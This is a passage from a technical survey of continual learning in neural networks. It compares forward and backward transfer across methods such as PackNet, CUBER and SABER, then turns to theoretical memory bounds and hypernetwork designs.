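Results on robot tasks used to look better. The Meta-World sequence comes from Continual World, a benchmark published in 2021 to draw attention to transfer as well as forgetting. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) reports a forward transfer of 0.26 for PackNet on its ten tasks, close to the 0.31 of fine-tuning. PackNet finished with an average success rate of 84%, compared with 10% for fine-tuning, which had forgotten almost everything. When the sequence went through the tasks twice, PackNet's transfer fell to 0.18, although it had already learned every task in the second half. Shrinking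 free capacity would explain the drop.

Wołczyk and colleagues also examined which parts of the learning system carry the transfer. They used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with two networks. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward they will bring. Training on a new task normally starts with 10,000 random actions to gather data, and the old actor can take over this exploration. For all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks, they carried over one or more of these parts from the first task to the second and started the rest afresh:

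| Carried over from the first task | Average forward transfer |
|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 |
| Exploration | 0.09 |
| Critic | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.35 |
| Critic with its body frozen, only the output layer trained | −1.29 |

The contributions sum almost exactly to the total, and the critic provides more than half of it. Freezing the critic's body gave negative transfer in all 100 pairs, though frozen features often work well in image classification. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that a frozen body makes the critic's estimates worse, which then harms the actor's training too. The test provides little evidence about progressive networks, because their columns add new weights beside the frozen ones.

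These results help explain the low transfer in the later Meta-World comparison. Malagón and colleagues restarted the critic for every task and every method, and applied the continual-learning methods only to the actor. Restarting the critic is common practice, but it discards the part that carried the most transfer in 2022. Exploration also began with random actions. Under these conditions, transfer was not especially high even when the same task was repeated.

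Other differences make the two sets of results hard to compare directly. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that the first version of the Meta-World tasks had faults in its reward function, which a second version fixed. Malagón and colleagues used the second version and a different implementation of the algorithm. Two of their ten tasks were too hard for any of the methods.

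The follow-up work also produced a stronger method, ClonEx-SAC. At the start of a task, it tries all the old policies and explores with the best one. To prevent forgetting, it trains the actor to reproduce its saved outputs on examples from earlier tasks, but does not constrain the critic. On the 20-task sequence, its transfer was 0.54 and its final success rate 87%, compared with 0.18 and 80% for PackNet. ClonEx-SAC had the highest transfer in this comparison without isolating any weights, but it has to store data from old tasks, which privacy rules may forbid.

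Exploring with the best old policy raised EWC's transfer on the 20 tasks from −0.14 to 0.28, but PackNet's only from 0.18 to 0.23. Malagón and colleagues did not combine this kind of exploration with fine-tuned copies, although the copies would make it easy.

### Comparisons from 2026

A newer test on the ten Continual World tasks found no positive transfer for any of these designs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, report the following:

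| Method | Forward transfer | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| FAME, their own method | −0.003 | 10 |
| Progressive networks | −0.034 | 3 |
| PackNet | −0.086 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.123 | 10 |
| CompoNet | −0.129 | 3 |

CompoNet had the highest score on the 20-task sequence in 2024 and has the lowest here. The ranking is not reliable with three seeds and such small differences, but the result does not support the idea that passing on outputs solves transfer between robot tasks. Progressive networks scored about the same in both comparisons, slightly below training from scratch.

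FAME chooses how much to take from earlier tasks by testing three starting points at the beginning of each task: the network from the previous task, a single network that combines knowledge from all earlier tasks, and a randomly initialized network. It continues with whichever performs best. Its score is almost the same as that of training from scratch, so its main benefit on this sequence was avoiding harmful transfer.

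The choice of benchmark may be part of the problem. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) offers an alternative with more realistic physics and more tasks, for a wheeled robot and a seven-joint arm. One of the arm scenarios follows the style of Continual World, and another uses direct joint control.

Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, address a different weakness of the usual sequences. Each new task normally contains something new, so a good score can come from fast learning as well as from reuse. Each of their six sequences instead ends with a task made up entirely of earlier ones. For example, a robot arm learns to pick up and place a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside. Other sequences change only the movements or only the appearance of the objects, which helps to show where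 reuse fails.

One study tested world models, which are networks that predict how the environment will respond to an action. It trained two ordinary world models with fine-tuning, replay, EWC or PackNet. A third, modular model added three new sub-networks, called experts, for each task and kept its old experts frozen. A trained router combined the outputs of all the experts. This resembles CompoNet, but the model passes forward predictions about the environment instead of actions, and these predictions may remain useful when the goal changes.

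Freezing the experts did not fully protect them. All tasks shared one encoder, which turns camera images into the experts' input, and it continued to train. An old expert could therefore receive different inputs for the same scene. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues also tested the model with an encoder that they had trained on demonstrations of all the tasks and then frozen. This helps diagnose the problem but is not a practical solution, since a robot has no demonstrations of its future tasks.

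The modular model balanced reuse and forgetting better than the conventional methods. But none of the methods fully solved the problem, even though the final task in each sequence required only what the robot had already practised.

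## Whether later learning can improve earlier tasks

Learning a later task can also improve an earlier one. A model that learned to rate restaurant reviews from a few hundred examples might rate them better after training on thousands of product reviews. In *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022) derived error bounds under which later tasks can improve earlier ones if the tasks are related. The bounds do not depend on the learning method, so they do not show how a neural network could achieve the gain. The knowledge-update stream of CTrL, where the first task returns with ten times as many images, indicates how large the gain might be.

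### The measure

The usual formula for backward transfer comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Let R_{j,i} be the accuracy on task i after training on task j. For T tasks,

BWT = 1/(T−1) × Σ_{i=1}^{T−1} ( R_{T,i} − R_{i,i} )

Each term is the final accuracy on an old task minus the accuracy just after the model learned it. The last task has no term, since nothing follows it. With three tasks:

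| Accuracy after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80% | | |
| Task 2 | 74% | 70% | |
| Task 3 | 76% | 72% | 90% |

Task 1 ends 4 points lower than it started and task 2 ends 2 points higher, so backward transfer is (−4 + 2)/2 = −1 point. This calculation leaves out the dip to 74%. Because backward transfer is an average, a value near zero can mean that nothing changed or that gains and losses cancelled out.

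High backward transfer can also come from learning the old tasks badly at first. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained their method, GEM, on 20 tasks of rotated digits. Backward transfer was +5 points with one pass through each task's data, +2 with two and −2 with five, while final accuracy rose from 86% to 89%. Much of the gain after a single pass probably came from later, similar tasks finishing the learning of earlier ones.

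### Why freezing rules out improvement

For methods that give each task separate weights, the value follows from the design:

1. The output for an old task depends only on the input and on the weights that this task uses.
2. Those weights are frozen, so they keep their values.
3. The same test input therefore gets the same output, however many tasks follow.
4. Every R_{T,i} equals R_{i,i}, so backward transfer is exactly zero.

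In the table above, a progressive network would have 80% three times in the column for task 1. Because step 3 rules out any change, later training can neither worsen nor improve performance on earlier tasks.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) lists a backward transfer of 0.00 ± 0.00 for progressive networks on two benchmarks with task labels. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.00 on all five of its benchmarks of dissimilar tasks for SupSup, winning subnetworks and Piggyback, which learns masks over a pretrained network. HAT lost 3 points on one of the five, so its gates probably did not fully protect the old weights.

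Methods that hold old predictions fixed also cannot improve earlier tasks, even if their weights change. GEM can, because it only prevents updates from raising the loss on stored examples of old tasks. It replaces an update that would raise this loss with the closest one that would not, and leaves an update that lowers it unchanged. The drawback is that GEM has to keep old data.

### Where the guarantee breaks

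The first step of the argument fails whenever later training can change the old outputs in another way, such as through a shared output layer. If a frozen feature has the value 2 and its output weight is 3, the old task gets 6. If a later task lowers that weight to 1, the old task gets 2, although its feature has not changed. PackNet avoids this by giving each task its own output layer.

Summing adapters also lets later learning affect earlier tasks, as the T5-Large results showed. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) reports the same pattern on three newer language models. IncLoRA, which adds a new adapter for each task, forgot less than a single adapter trained on each task in turn, but still forgot a lot.

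Accuracy on old tasks can also fall when the task label is missing, because an old image then has to be told apart from the classes of later tasks as well. Many methods also run every adapter on every input. *Non-Forgetting Knowledge Allocation with Bi-level Competition for Class-Incremental Learning* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a shark. If the method averages all adapters equally, the one that learned about sharks supplies half of the features after two tasks and a tenth after ten. In the paper's tests, backward transfer for EASE, a method with one adapter per task, ranged from −1.3 to −12.2 points. *PaLoRA* (2026) compares two LoRA methods on long sequences of image tasks, and even the better one lost 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.1 on ImageNet-A after 50 tasks.

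Later training has usually made a network worse at earlier tasks, though in principle it could make it better. Ordinary training on a new task minimizes only that task's loss, so any gain on an old task is accidental. Malagón and colleagues included two methods in their comparison that did not store each task's weights and so could have improved on old tasks. Both forgot heavily, and neither improved on any earlier task.

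### CUBER: updating old weights in helpful directions

Deliberately improving an earlier task means letting old weights change again. This is risky in designs with forward transfer, because later tasks also depend on those weights. For example, changing column 1 of a progressive network would alter the features that columns 2 and 3 were trained on.

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Not-Forgetting*, tried it in a network of fixed size without storing old data. Their method, CUBER, normally removes from each update the part that lies along the input directions of old tasks, much as SPACE-LoRA does, but it keeps that part when it seems likely to help an old task. It checks two conditions for each layer and each old task:

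- At least half the length of the new task's gradient lies along the old task's input directions.
- The new gradient agrees in direction with a gradient stored from the old task.

Suppose the old inputs to a layer all point along (1, 0) and the new gradient is (3, 4). The part of the gradient along the old direction has length 3, which is 60% of the total length of 5, so the first condition holds. If the stored old gradient is (0.2, 0), the dot product of the two gradients is 0.6. Because it is positive, a step that lowers the new loss should also lower the old one, and CUBER applies the whole update with a penalty on large movements. If the stored gradient is (−0.2, 0), the dot product is negative and the tasks conflict, so CUBER applies only (0, 4), which doesn't change the layer's output for old inputs. CUBER keeps checking the sign of the dot product during training and stops changing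 the old weights once the gradients conflict.

Lin and colleagues proved that the loss on old tasks does not rise if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The largest step the theorem allows is proportional to ε₂, the required degree of alignment. Their main experiments set ε₂ to 0, which only rules out opposing gradients. The allowed step is then zero, so the theorem does not cover these experiments. With stricter values of 0.2 and 0.5, backward transfer on Split CIFAR-100 was only 0.03 and 0.01 points.

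CUBER's measured gains were tiny. Backward transfer was +0.13 points on Split CIFAR-100, +0.23 on MiniImageNet (20 tasks of small photographs), and zero on five unrelated datasets. In a further test, several neighbouring tasks shared five of their ten classes, which should make improvement easier, but the gain was only 0.28 points. The closest earlier method, TRGP, lost 0.18 points on that test.

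### Eidetic Learning: giving an old task new neurons

An old task can also get extra weights while its original ones stay frozen. Dronen and Balestriero (2025), in *Eidetic Learning*, propose this as an extension of their pruning method, which is similar to PackNet but works on whole neurons. After each task, the method removes neurons until accuracy on the training set drops below a threshold, and freezes the rest. It also deletes every connection from a removed neuron to a frozen one in a later layer, so the removed neurons can learn the next task without affecting the old one.

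To improve performance on task 1 after learning task 2, they suggest pruning again to free some neurons, then retraining on task 1 while changing only those neurons and task 1's output layer. The freed neurons could use features from task 2, and task 1 would keep all its old neurons. They did not test this.

The proposal has two drawbacks. Neurons given to task 1 are no longer available for task 3, so in a nearly full network, improving old tasks would leave less room for new ones. Retraining also normally needs examples of task 1, though Dronen and Balestriero say this depends on whether the data distribution stays the same. In their experiments this would not be an extra requirement, because the component that guesses the task already trains on data from all the tasks.

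Retraining the output layer also gives up the exact guarantee. Keeping a copy of the old layer would restore it, since an operator could compare the two on held-out examples and go back if the new one is worse.

### SABER: refining old prompts

SABER (Tiwari and Ji, *Turning Back Without Forgetting*, ICML 2026) is the most direct attempt to get backward transfer from separate weights, and it stores no old examples. The separate weights are soft prompts, each made of ten trainable vectors that go in front of the text's embeddings. Each task has its own prompt, selected by a task label, and the language model stays frozen.

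Tiwari and Ji first tried the obvious approach, which is to train an old prompt further on the new task's data with no restrictions. This hurt accuracy on the old task in all eight pairs they list, including the four pairs of related tasks:

| Old task | New task | Related? | Old task before | Old task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment) | Amazon (sentiment) | yes | 60.3% | 48.2% |
| IMDb (sentiment) | Amazon (sentiment) | yes | 95.8% | 91.4% |
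| BoolQ (questions) | MultiRC (questions) | yes | 83.2% | 79.2% |
| IMDb (sentiment) | SST-2 (sentiment) | yes | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| WiC (word meanings) | MultiRC (questions) | no | 51.4% | 35.4% |
| MNLI (inference) | Yahoo (topics) | no | 86.7% | 84.7% |

The largest drop among the related pairs was 12 points, for Yelp after Amazon, even though both tasks classify the sentiment of reviews. SABER therefore restricts which prompts it updates and how it updates them.

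To decide which earlier prompts to update, SABER tests whether their tasks are related to the new one. It has two alternative tests. The first, used in SABER-P, relies on gradients. After training on a task, SABER-P stores the three main directions of the gradients for that task's prompt, along with the average gradient. When a new task arrives, it calculates the new task's gradient for the old prompt. The tasks count as related if at least 10% of that gradient's length lies along the three stored directions and it points the same general way as the stored average. These are essentially CUBER's two conditions. The 10% threshold is well above chance, since a T5-Large prompt has 10,240 numbers and a random gradient would have only about 1.7% of its length along three given directions.

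The second test, in SABER-L, measures the average gap between the two tasks' losses without any prompt, then again with the old task's prompt on both. The score is the reduction in the gap, and SABER-L treats the tasks as related if the score is at least 0.2. Suppose that without a prompt, the old task's losses on three batches are 1, 2 and 3 and the new task's are 3, 4 and 5, a gap of 2. With the old task's prompt, the losses fall to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the old task and 1, 1.5 and 2 for the new one, a gap of 0.5. The score is 1.5, so SABER-L treats the tasks as related.

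Once the new prompt has mostly stopped changing, SABER takes a few small steps on each related old prompt, using the new task's data. It removes the part of each step that lies along the old task's stored directions. It then adds the direction it has just used to the stored ones, so later refinements cannot undo the change.

CUBER and SABER thus draw opposite conclusions from much the same test. When two tasks agree, CUBER allows changes along the old task's own directions, but SABER still forbids them. Tiwari and Ji compared the options on six pairs of tasks. On average, updates along the old task's directions lowered accuracy on that task by 0.7 points, unrestricted updates raised it by 0.7, and SABER's updates raised it by 2.15. With SABER, one pair gained 8 points and the other five gained 1 point on average.

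These numbers also conflict with the earlier ones. Here, unrestricted updates improved performance on Yelp by 0.5 points after training on Amazon, while the table above shows a loss of 12.1. Tiwari and Ji do not explain the difference. A smaller step size in the second test could account for it, since SABER refines old prompts at a learning rate 300 times lower than the one for new T5-Large prompts.

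It is also unclear why SABER's steps should help the old task. The old task's gradients lie mostly along the protected directions, so a small step at right angles to them should leave the old loss almost unchanged. Any gain has to come from the weaker directions that are not among the three stored. Tiwari and Ji prove that their steps never move along protected directions and do not raise the new task's loss. The proof does not cover the old task's loss, so the evidence that old tasks improve is entirely experimental.

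### What SABER achieved

The main experiments used two benchmarks of 15 language tasks each, with three runs per result. Long Sequence consists of classification tasks, while SuperNI also includes tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. Average performance is the mean final score over all 15 tasks. The table shows SABER-P in the setup where each new task can also draw on earlier prompts, for the first task order, next to the best rival by average performance:

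| Model and benchmark | SABER-P, backward transfer | SABER-P, average performance | Best rival, backward transfer | Best rival, average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, Long Sequence | +1.76 | 80.5 | −0.45 | 78.1 |
| T5-Large, SuperNI | +1.86 | 45.5 | −0.11 | 43.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Long Sequence | +1.56 | 82.9 | −0.27 | 79.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SuperNI | +2.13 | 48.7 | −0.75 | 47.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B, Long Sequence | +2.14 | 84.0 | −0.27 | 81.0 |

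Backward transfer was between +0.12 and +3.12 points across all versions, models and task orders. In the first row, SABER-P and the competing method initially learned the tasks about equally well, with averages of 78.8 and 78.6, so nearly all of the final difference comes from later changes in performance on old tasks.

Removing either restriction made backward transfer negative for T5-Large on the Long Sequence benchmark. It was +1.95 with the full method, −1.78 without the test of relatedness and −0.75 without the protected directions.

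ProgPrompt, one of the rival methods, never updates its old prompts, so with a task label its backward transfer should be exactly zero. The measured value was −0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so either some part of the evaluation varies between runs or another part of the system is changing. With this much variation, a gain of a few tenths of a point would mean little, but a gain of 2 points is well outside the range.

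### What the stored directions cost

On T5-Large, a prompt has ten vectors of 1,024 numbers each and takes 40 KB at 32 bits per number. The three stored directions and the average gradient are each as large as the prompt, so they take 160 KB per task. This matches the 2,400 KB that Tiwari and Ji report for 15 tasks. LLaMA-2-7B has vectors four times as long, so the same statistics for 15 tasks would take about 9.6 MB.

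The reported storage for SABER-L is only 60 KB after 15 tasks, but that covers only the loss statistics used to test whether tasks are related. Both versions must also store the protected directions for the updates, which take another 1.8 MB on T5-Large. Every refinement step adds a direction to the old prompt's list. If each new task refined every earlier prompt by one step, 15 tasks would add 105 directions, or 4.2 MB, and the total would grow with the square of the number of tasks.

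All of this is small compared with a model of about 3 GB. Training time is the larger overhead. On T5-Large, SABER-P took 34% longer to train than the same prompt method without refinement, and on LLaMA-2-7B it took 44% longer.

### How large the gains have been

Backward transfer has rarely exceeded 3 points, and the larger figures are doubtful. When Wang, Wu and colleagues retested CUBER on MiniImageNet, they measured +7 points with a standard deviation of 4, about 30 times the gain Lin and colleagues had reported. On three of the other four benchmarks they used, CUBER lost 1 or 2 points.

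Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested four sequences of very similar tasks, where improvement should be easiest. In two, each task uses one person's handwriting, and in the other two, each task is to tell whether a particular celebrity is smiling. Their method, ETCL, gives every task a frozen masked network and unfreezes only the output-layer weights of similar old tasks. Its backward transfer was between +0.8 and +1.4 points, while its forward transfer was between +9.5 and +12.0. The highest backward transfer in the comparison was TRGP's +3.0 on one of the handwriting sequences.

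Backward gains are probably smaller because an old task has had its full training before the new one arrives. Later learning can help the old task only with what the model did not learn from that task's own data, whereas a new task can use old features from the start of training. Backward gains can be easier to see when training on the old tasks was incomplete. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) tested a model on simple tasks built from shared phases, such as remembering a cue and then responding to it. The loss on earlier tasks kept falling after training switched to a new task.

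A fair test would compare these gains with those from training the old task again on its own data, which Tiwari and Ji did not do. Storing that data would have taken little space in their setting. At two bytes per token, 1,000 training texts of at most 256 tokens take no more than 512 KB, about three times the size of the gradient statistics stored for a T5-Large task. Training the old prompt further on these texts might bring the same 2 points or more.

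The CUBER experiments offer indirect evidence. One network trained on all tasks together reached 79.6% on Split CIFAR-100 and 69.5% on MiniImageNet, compared with 75.5% and 62.7% for CUBER. These gaps of about 4 and 7 points are far larger than CUBER's backward gains, but CUBER did slightly better than joint training on the other two benchmarks. The joint-training figures for Split CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet are also uncertain, because Wang, Wu and colleagues list the same numbers as the results of separate networks. Under either label, access to all the data improved accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet more than careful updates without it.

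If the old data is available, a design with separate weights can try to improve an old task without changing its existing weights. It can treat the task as a new one, train a fresh column or adapter that draws on everything learned since, and switch the task label to the new version only if it does better on held-out examples. Any improvement counts as forward transfer, and the old version remains as a fallback. Each task revisited this way adds one more set of weights. Methods like SABER are mainly useful where privacy rules or missing records make the old data unavailable.

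## Whether memory must grow with the number of tasks

Nearly every design so far stores something extra for each new task. Theorists have tried to determine whether any method could avoid this. The answer depends on how much the tasks have in common, how often the learner sees each task and whether it gets task labels.

### A lower bound for learners that see each task once

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) studies a learner that goes through k tasks in order and must label each example 0 or 1. It can draw any number of examples from the current task, but when the task ends it keeps only a limited number of bits. After the last task, it must produce a single function that works on all the tasks.

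They proved that for some families of labelling rules, any such learner needs at least

constant × k · d · b / ε bits

of memory. The constant does not depend on the other quantities, which are:

- k, the number of tasks.
- b, the number of bits it takes to write down one example. A black-and-white image of 784 pixels takes 784 bits.
- d, the VC dimension, which measures how complex the family of rules is. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 above some threshold, 0 below it" have d = 1. They can give one number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.
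- ε, the error rate allowed on each task, which the theorem takes to be at most 1%.

The learner must succeed with 99% probability. It may output any function, not just a rule from the family, so the bound also covers neural networks.

Learning one such task takes about d/ε examples, or d · b/ε bits, so the bound is roughly the memory needed to store a full training set for every task. With k = 100, d = 1,000, b = 784 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 980 MB, ignoring the constant.

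This is surprising because the tasks do not conflict. Chen and colleagues assume that a single rule from the family fits all of them, and storing one rule takes only about d · b bits, or 98 KB here. The learner needs the rest of the memory because the early tasks don't determine which details will matter for a later one.

### Why the learner cannot discard the details

The proof treats the learning problem as a game for three players, Alice, Bob and Charlie. A simplified version, which leaves out ε and uses short examples, gives a bound of about k · d bits.

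Imagine k tables with d rows each, where every row has k · d numbered positions. An example is one position in one row of one table. With three tables and two rows, each row has six positions, and the tasks could look like this:

| Task | Table | Positions in row 1 | Positions in row 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 5 | 0 |

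The positions in the first three tasks are random. The last task returns to a random table and gives the label 0 to half of the positions in each row, always leaving out the one that had the label 1. The game then goes as follows:

1. Alice trains the learner on tasks 1 to 3 and passes its memory to Bob.
2. Bob continues the training on task 4 and passes the memory to Charlie.
3. Charlie gets one position from table 2, such as row 1, position 5, and has to label it using only that memory. Half the time it is the position from task 2, and half the time it is one of Bob's.
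4. Alice doesn't know which table and row Charlie will get. If her message is much shorter than k · d bits, it contains on average far less than one bit about the position that matters.
5. Bob then can't tell Charlie which position had the label 1, so he has to describe his own set of zeros. Describing half of the k · d positions in a row takes about k · d bits.

One of the two messages must therefore be about k · d bits long. Both messages are the learner's memory, so the memory must be that large too.

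The third player, Charlie, ensures that the final function fits in memory. With only two players, Alice could send the short rule "everything is 1", and Bob could output a function that gives 0 on his own examples and follows Alice's rule everywhere else. This function is correct, but Bob would use his full list of examples to compute it.

With longer examples, the players can split all positions into 100 random groups beforehand, so that Alice only sends the group of each of her positions. Charlie answers 1 if his position is in the right group, and is usually correct. To rule this out, the full proof replaces single positions with lines in a grid of points, which take more bits to identify. It also spreads each task over about 1/(100ε) tables, so that a learner with error ε cannot ignore any of them.

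### Whether every task needs a new model

Chen and colleagues take the bound to mean that a learner essentially needs a new model for each task. This conclusion requires several further premises:

- The learner gets no task label at test time.
- The tasks share nothing that would let the learner store them more compactly.
- The tasks are as awkward as those in the proof.
- The extra memory has to take the form of new weights.
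- The learner sees each task only once.

The designs in this report usually have a task label, and the bound does not apply when they do. In the example above, a learner with a label could answer 1 on tasks 1 to 3 and 0 on task 4 without storing any positions. More generally, it could store one rule per task, for a total of k · d · b bits, which is less than the bound by a factor of 1/ε.

Counting bits gives a simpler argument for growth that holds even with task labels. If every task needs R bits that no other task supplies, K tasks need K × R bits, and a network that holds C bits cannot learn more than C/R of them. *Context Channel Capacity* uses this to prove an "impossibility triangle", which says that if the sequence of independent tasks is long enough, no learner with a fixed number of weights can train on each task's data in turn without forgetting anything.

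How soon this limit applies depends on R. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million 32-bit weights holds at most 358 million bits. If each task needed a million bits of its own, the network could hold at most 358 tasks, and probably far fewer because trained weights are highly redundant. Until the network is full, the information it stores can grow linearly with the number of tasks while the number of weights stays the same, as in PackNet.

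R also falls when tasks overlap. Alice's positions are independent random numbers, so one table gives no information about another. If each position were one higher than in the table before, the learner could store the pattern instead of every table. Real tasks probably fall between these two cases. On a stream of 100 tasks, MNTDP matched new tasks to related old ones often enough to use less than half the memory of separate networks.

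Chen and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds do not always predict practical difficulty. They prove only that some family of rules is this hard, using a last task that depends on a single random detail of an earlier one. A hospital adding a new scanner is unlikely to face such a task, though it could face one that depends on details a compact model has discarded.

The bound is on the total number of bits the learner carries forward, including stored examples. So even if memory has to grow, it can grow through a replay buffer instead of new weights.

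### Several passes over the tasks

The premise that the learner sees each task only once matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that goes through the whole sequence c times and needs only about

(k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b bits,

times logarithmic terms and powers of c. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, k/ε is 10,000, and the leading factor falls quickly:

| Passes | Leading factor, multiplied by d · b |
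|---|---|
| 1 (lower bound) | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 16 | 3.2 |

The omitted terms matter. With d = 1,000, the more detailed formula in the proof gives about 1,070 · d · b for four passes and 170 · d · b for eight, still ignoring constants. Eight passes would therefore reduce the single-pass bound by a factor of about 60, not 1,000.

The algorithm uses boosting, which combines several weak classifiers into a strong one. In each pass it collects a small training sample from all the tasks, without storing the tasks themselves, and favours examples that its earlier classifiers got wrong. When a new task arrives, each example in the sample may be replaced by one from that task, with a probability equal to the new task's share of the total weight so far. If the first three tasks have weights 1, 1 and 2, the probability at the third task is 2/4. At the end of each pass,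 the algorithm trains one classifier on the sample, and after the last pass all the classifiers vote on each label.

The vote matters because it usually produces a rule outside the original family. Chen and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to that family can reduce memory by at most a factor of about c³ with c passes, up to logarithmic terms.

A learner cannot make a second pass over data it no longer has, but a delivery robot that serves the same buildings every week makes 52 passes a year. For such a system, the bound gives no reason to expect memory to grow in proportion to the number of buildings.

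### Remembering every acceptable solution

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) is an earlier theoretical analysis of the same difficulty in terms of the network's weights. It allows any yes-or-no test of whether a network still performs a task, such as a loss below some limit. Each task then has a set of weights that pass the test, and a learner that never forgets must always end up with weights that belong to all of these sets.

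In the one-weight example, the loss is (w − 4)² on task A and w² on task B. If a loss of up to 4 is acceptable on each task, w can be anywhere from 2 to 6 for task A and from −2 to 2 for task B, so only w = 2 suits both. A learner that stores only w = 4 after task A can't determine that 2 is acceptable for A and 1 is not.

Knoblauch and colleagues call the required knowledge perfect memory. Roughly, the learner has to keep enough information about the acceptable sets to find their overlap with those of later tasks. They also proved that finding the overlap is in general NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, so practical methods can only approximate it.

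They think this helps explain why replay tends to beat penalties on important weights, because stored examples give more information about which weights are acceptable than a single old value per weight does. However, the result is weaker evidence for memory growth than its title suggests. According to Chen and colleagues, it implies a memory of only about d · b bits, which does not increase with the number of tasks, and it covers only learners that output a rule from the original family.

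If each task has its own weights, the learner does not have to find values that work for all the tasks. It can freeze task A's weight at 4 and need not store which other values would have worked.

### Generating each task's weights from a short code

Some researchers argue that a network of fixed size can serve many tasks if it produces a different set of weights for each one. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another, called the target network. *Continual learning with hypernetworks* (von Oswald, Henning and colleagues, 2019) introduced a design in which each task has a short list of trainable numbers, its embedding, which the hypernetwork turns into a full set of target network weights for that task.

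Training on a new task changes the hypernetwork, which could ruin the weights it generates for old tasks. The method therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

β × average over old tasks of ‖ new weights for the task − old weights for the task ‖²

A copy of the hypernetwork, made before the new task, generates the old weights. The method needs the old embeddings but no old data. It rehearses one set of weights per old task instead of thousands of examples, though the computation needed for the penalty grows with the number of tasks.

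von Oswald and colleagues report that these networks remembered long sequences of tasks well, even when the hypernetwork had no more weights than its target. Because the penalty only discourages changes, old tasks do not have the exact guarantee that freezing gives.

A hypernetwork still has to store the following:

- One embedding per task. At 32 numbers each, 1,000 tasks need 32,000 numbers, so this part grows linearly but very slowly.
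- The generator itself. If its last hidden layer has 100 units and the target has 11.2 million weights, a direct output layer needs 1.1 billion weights.
- Chunk embeddings, if the generator produces the target in pieces to avoid such a large output layer. All tasks share these, so later training has to leave them nearly unchanged. *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (2023) describes a version that applies the same penalty to them, while *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) freezes them after the first task.

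Generating the weights in chunks makes the generator much smaller. With c weights per chunk, the output layer has 100 × c weights, and the chunk embeddings, at 32 numbers each, add 32 × 11.2 million/c. The total is smallest at c ≈ 1,900, where it is about 379,000, or 3.4% of the target. *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) shows that, in general, the size of such a generator grows at least with the square root of the target's size.

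This is only the size needed to produce an output of the right shape. The embedding can be short only because it selects information the generator already stores. SupSup's random network, by contrast, contains no information about any task, so each task needs a mask thousands of times longer than an embedding. Tasks that have nothing in common need the same amount of information under either method, so the counting argument applies to the generator too.

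### How far the hypernetwork evidence goes

*Context Channel Capacity* argues that hypernetworks escape the impossibility triangle because they regenerate the weights for each task instead of keeping one set for all of them. Its central measure is the amount of information, in bits, that can flow from a signal identifying the task into the weights that make the prediction. Telling K tasks apart takes log2(K) bits, or 2.3 bits for five tasks. The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on forgetting:

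forgetting ≥ (1 − capacity / log2 K) × worst possible forgetting

The experiments used the five tasks of Split MNIST, and all methods had to choose among all ten digits:

| Method | Information about the task reaches the weights | Access to data from other tasks | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | no | none | 18.7% | 97.1 points |
| EWC | no | none | 18.9% | 97.6 points |
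| Replay | no | 200 stored examples per task | 85.9% | 12.5 points |
| CFlow, which adjusts its weights step by step | no, it ignored the signal | training covered all tasks repeatedly | 92.4% | 6.1 points |
| Hypernetwork with a task label | yes | training covered all tasks together | 98.8% | 0 |

The hypernetwork clearly used its task signal. When it received the wrong task's label, its accuracy dropped to 1.2%, while CFlow's did not change.

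But the results contradict the theorem. It predicts the worst possible forgetting when capacity is zero, yet forgetting with replay was only 12.5 points. The proof assumes that weights which do not identify the task perform at chance level, but one set of weights might recognise all ten digits, and replay comes close to this.

The comparison also does not test continual learning for hypernetworks, because the hypernetwork trained on randomly chosen tasks throughout and so had no opportunity to forget. Accuracy in the table tracks access to other tasks' data about as closely as it tracks the task signal.

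The hypernetwork also takes more storage than a separate network for each of the experiment's five tasks would. The target network has only 4,842 weights, but the generator multiplies a list of 64 numbers by a matrix of 4,842 × 64 = 309,888 weights, as many as in 64 separate target networks. The paper reports that the hypernetwork has fewer than 100,000 weights, which is inconsistent with these dimensions.

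*Context Channel Capacity* also estimates that the task signal could distinguish about 10¹⁸ tasks. This estimate counts possible codes, not the useful networks they could generate. All the generated weights are combinations of the same 64 directions added to one starting point, so a long list of unrelated tasks would soon exceed what they can represent.

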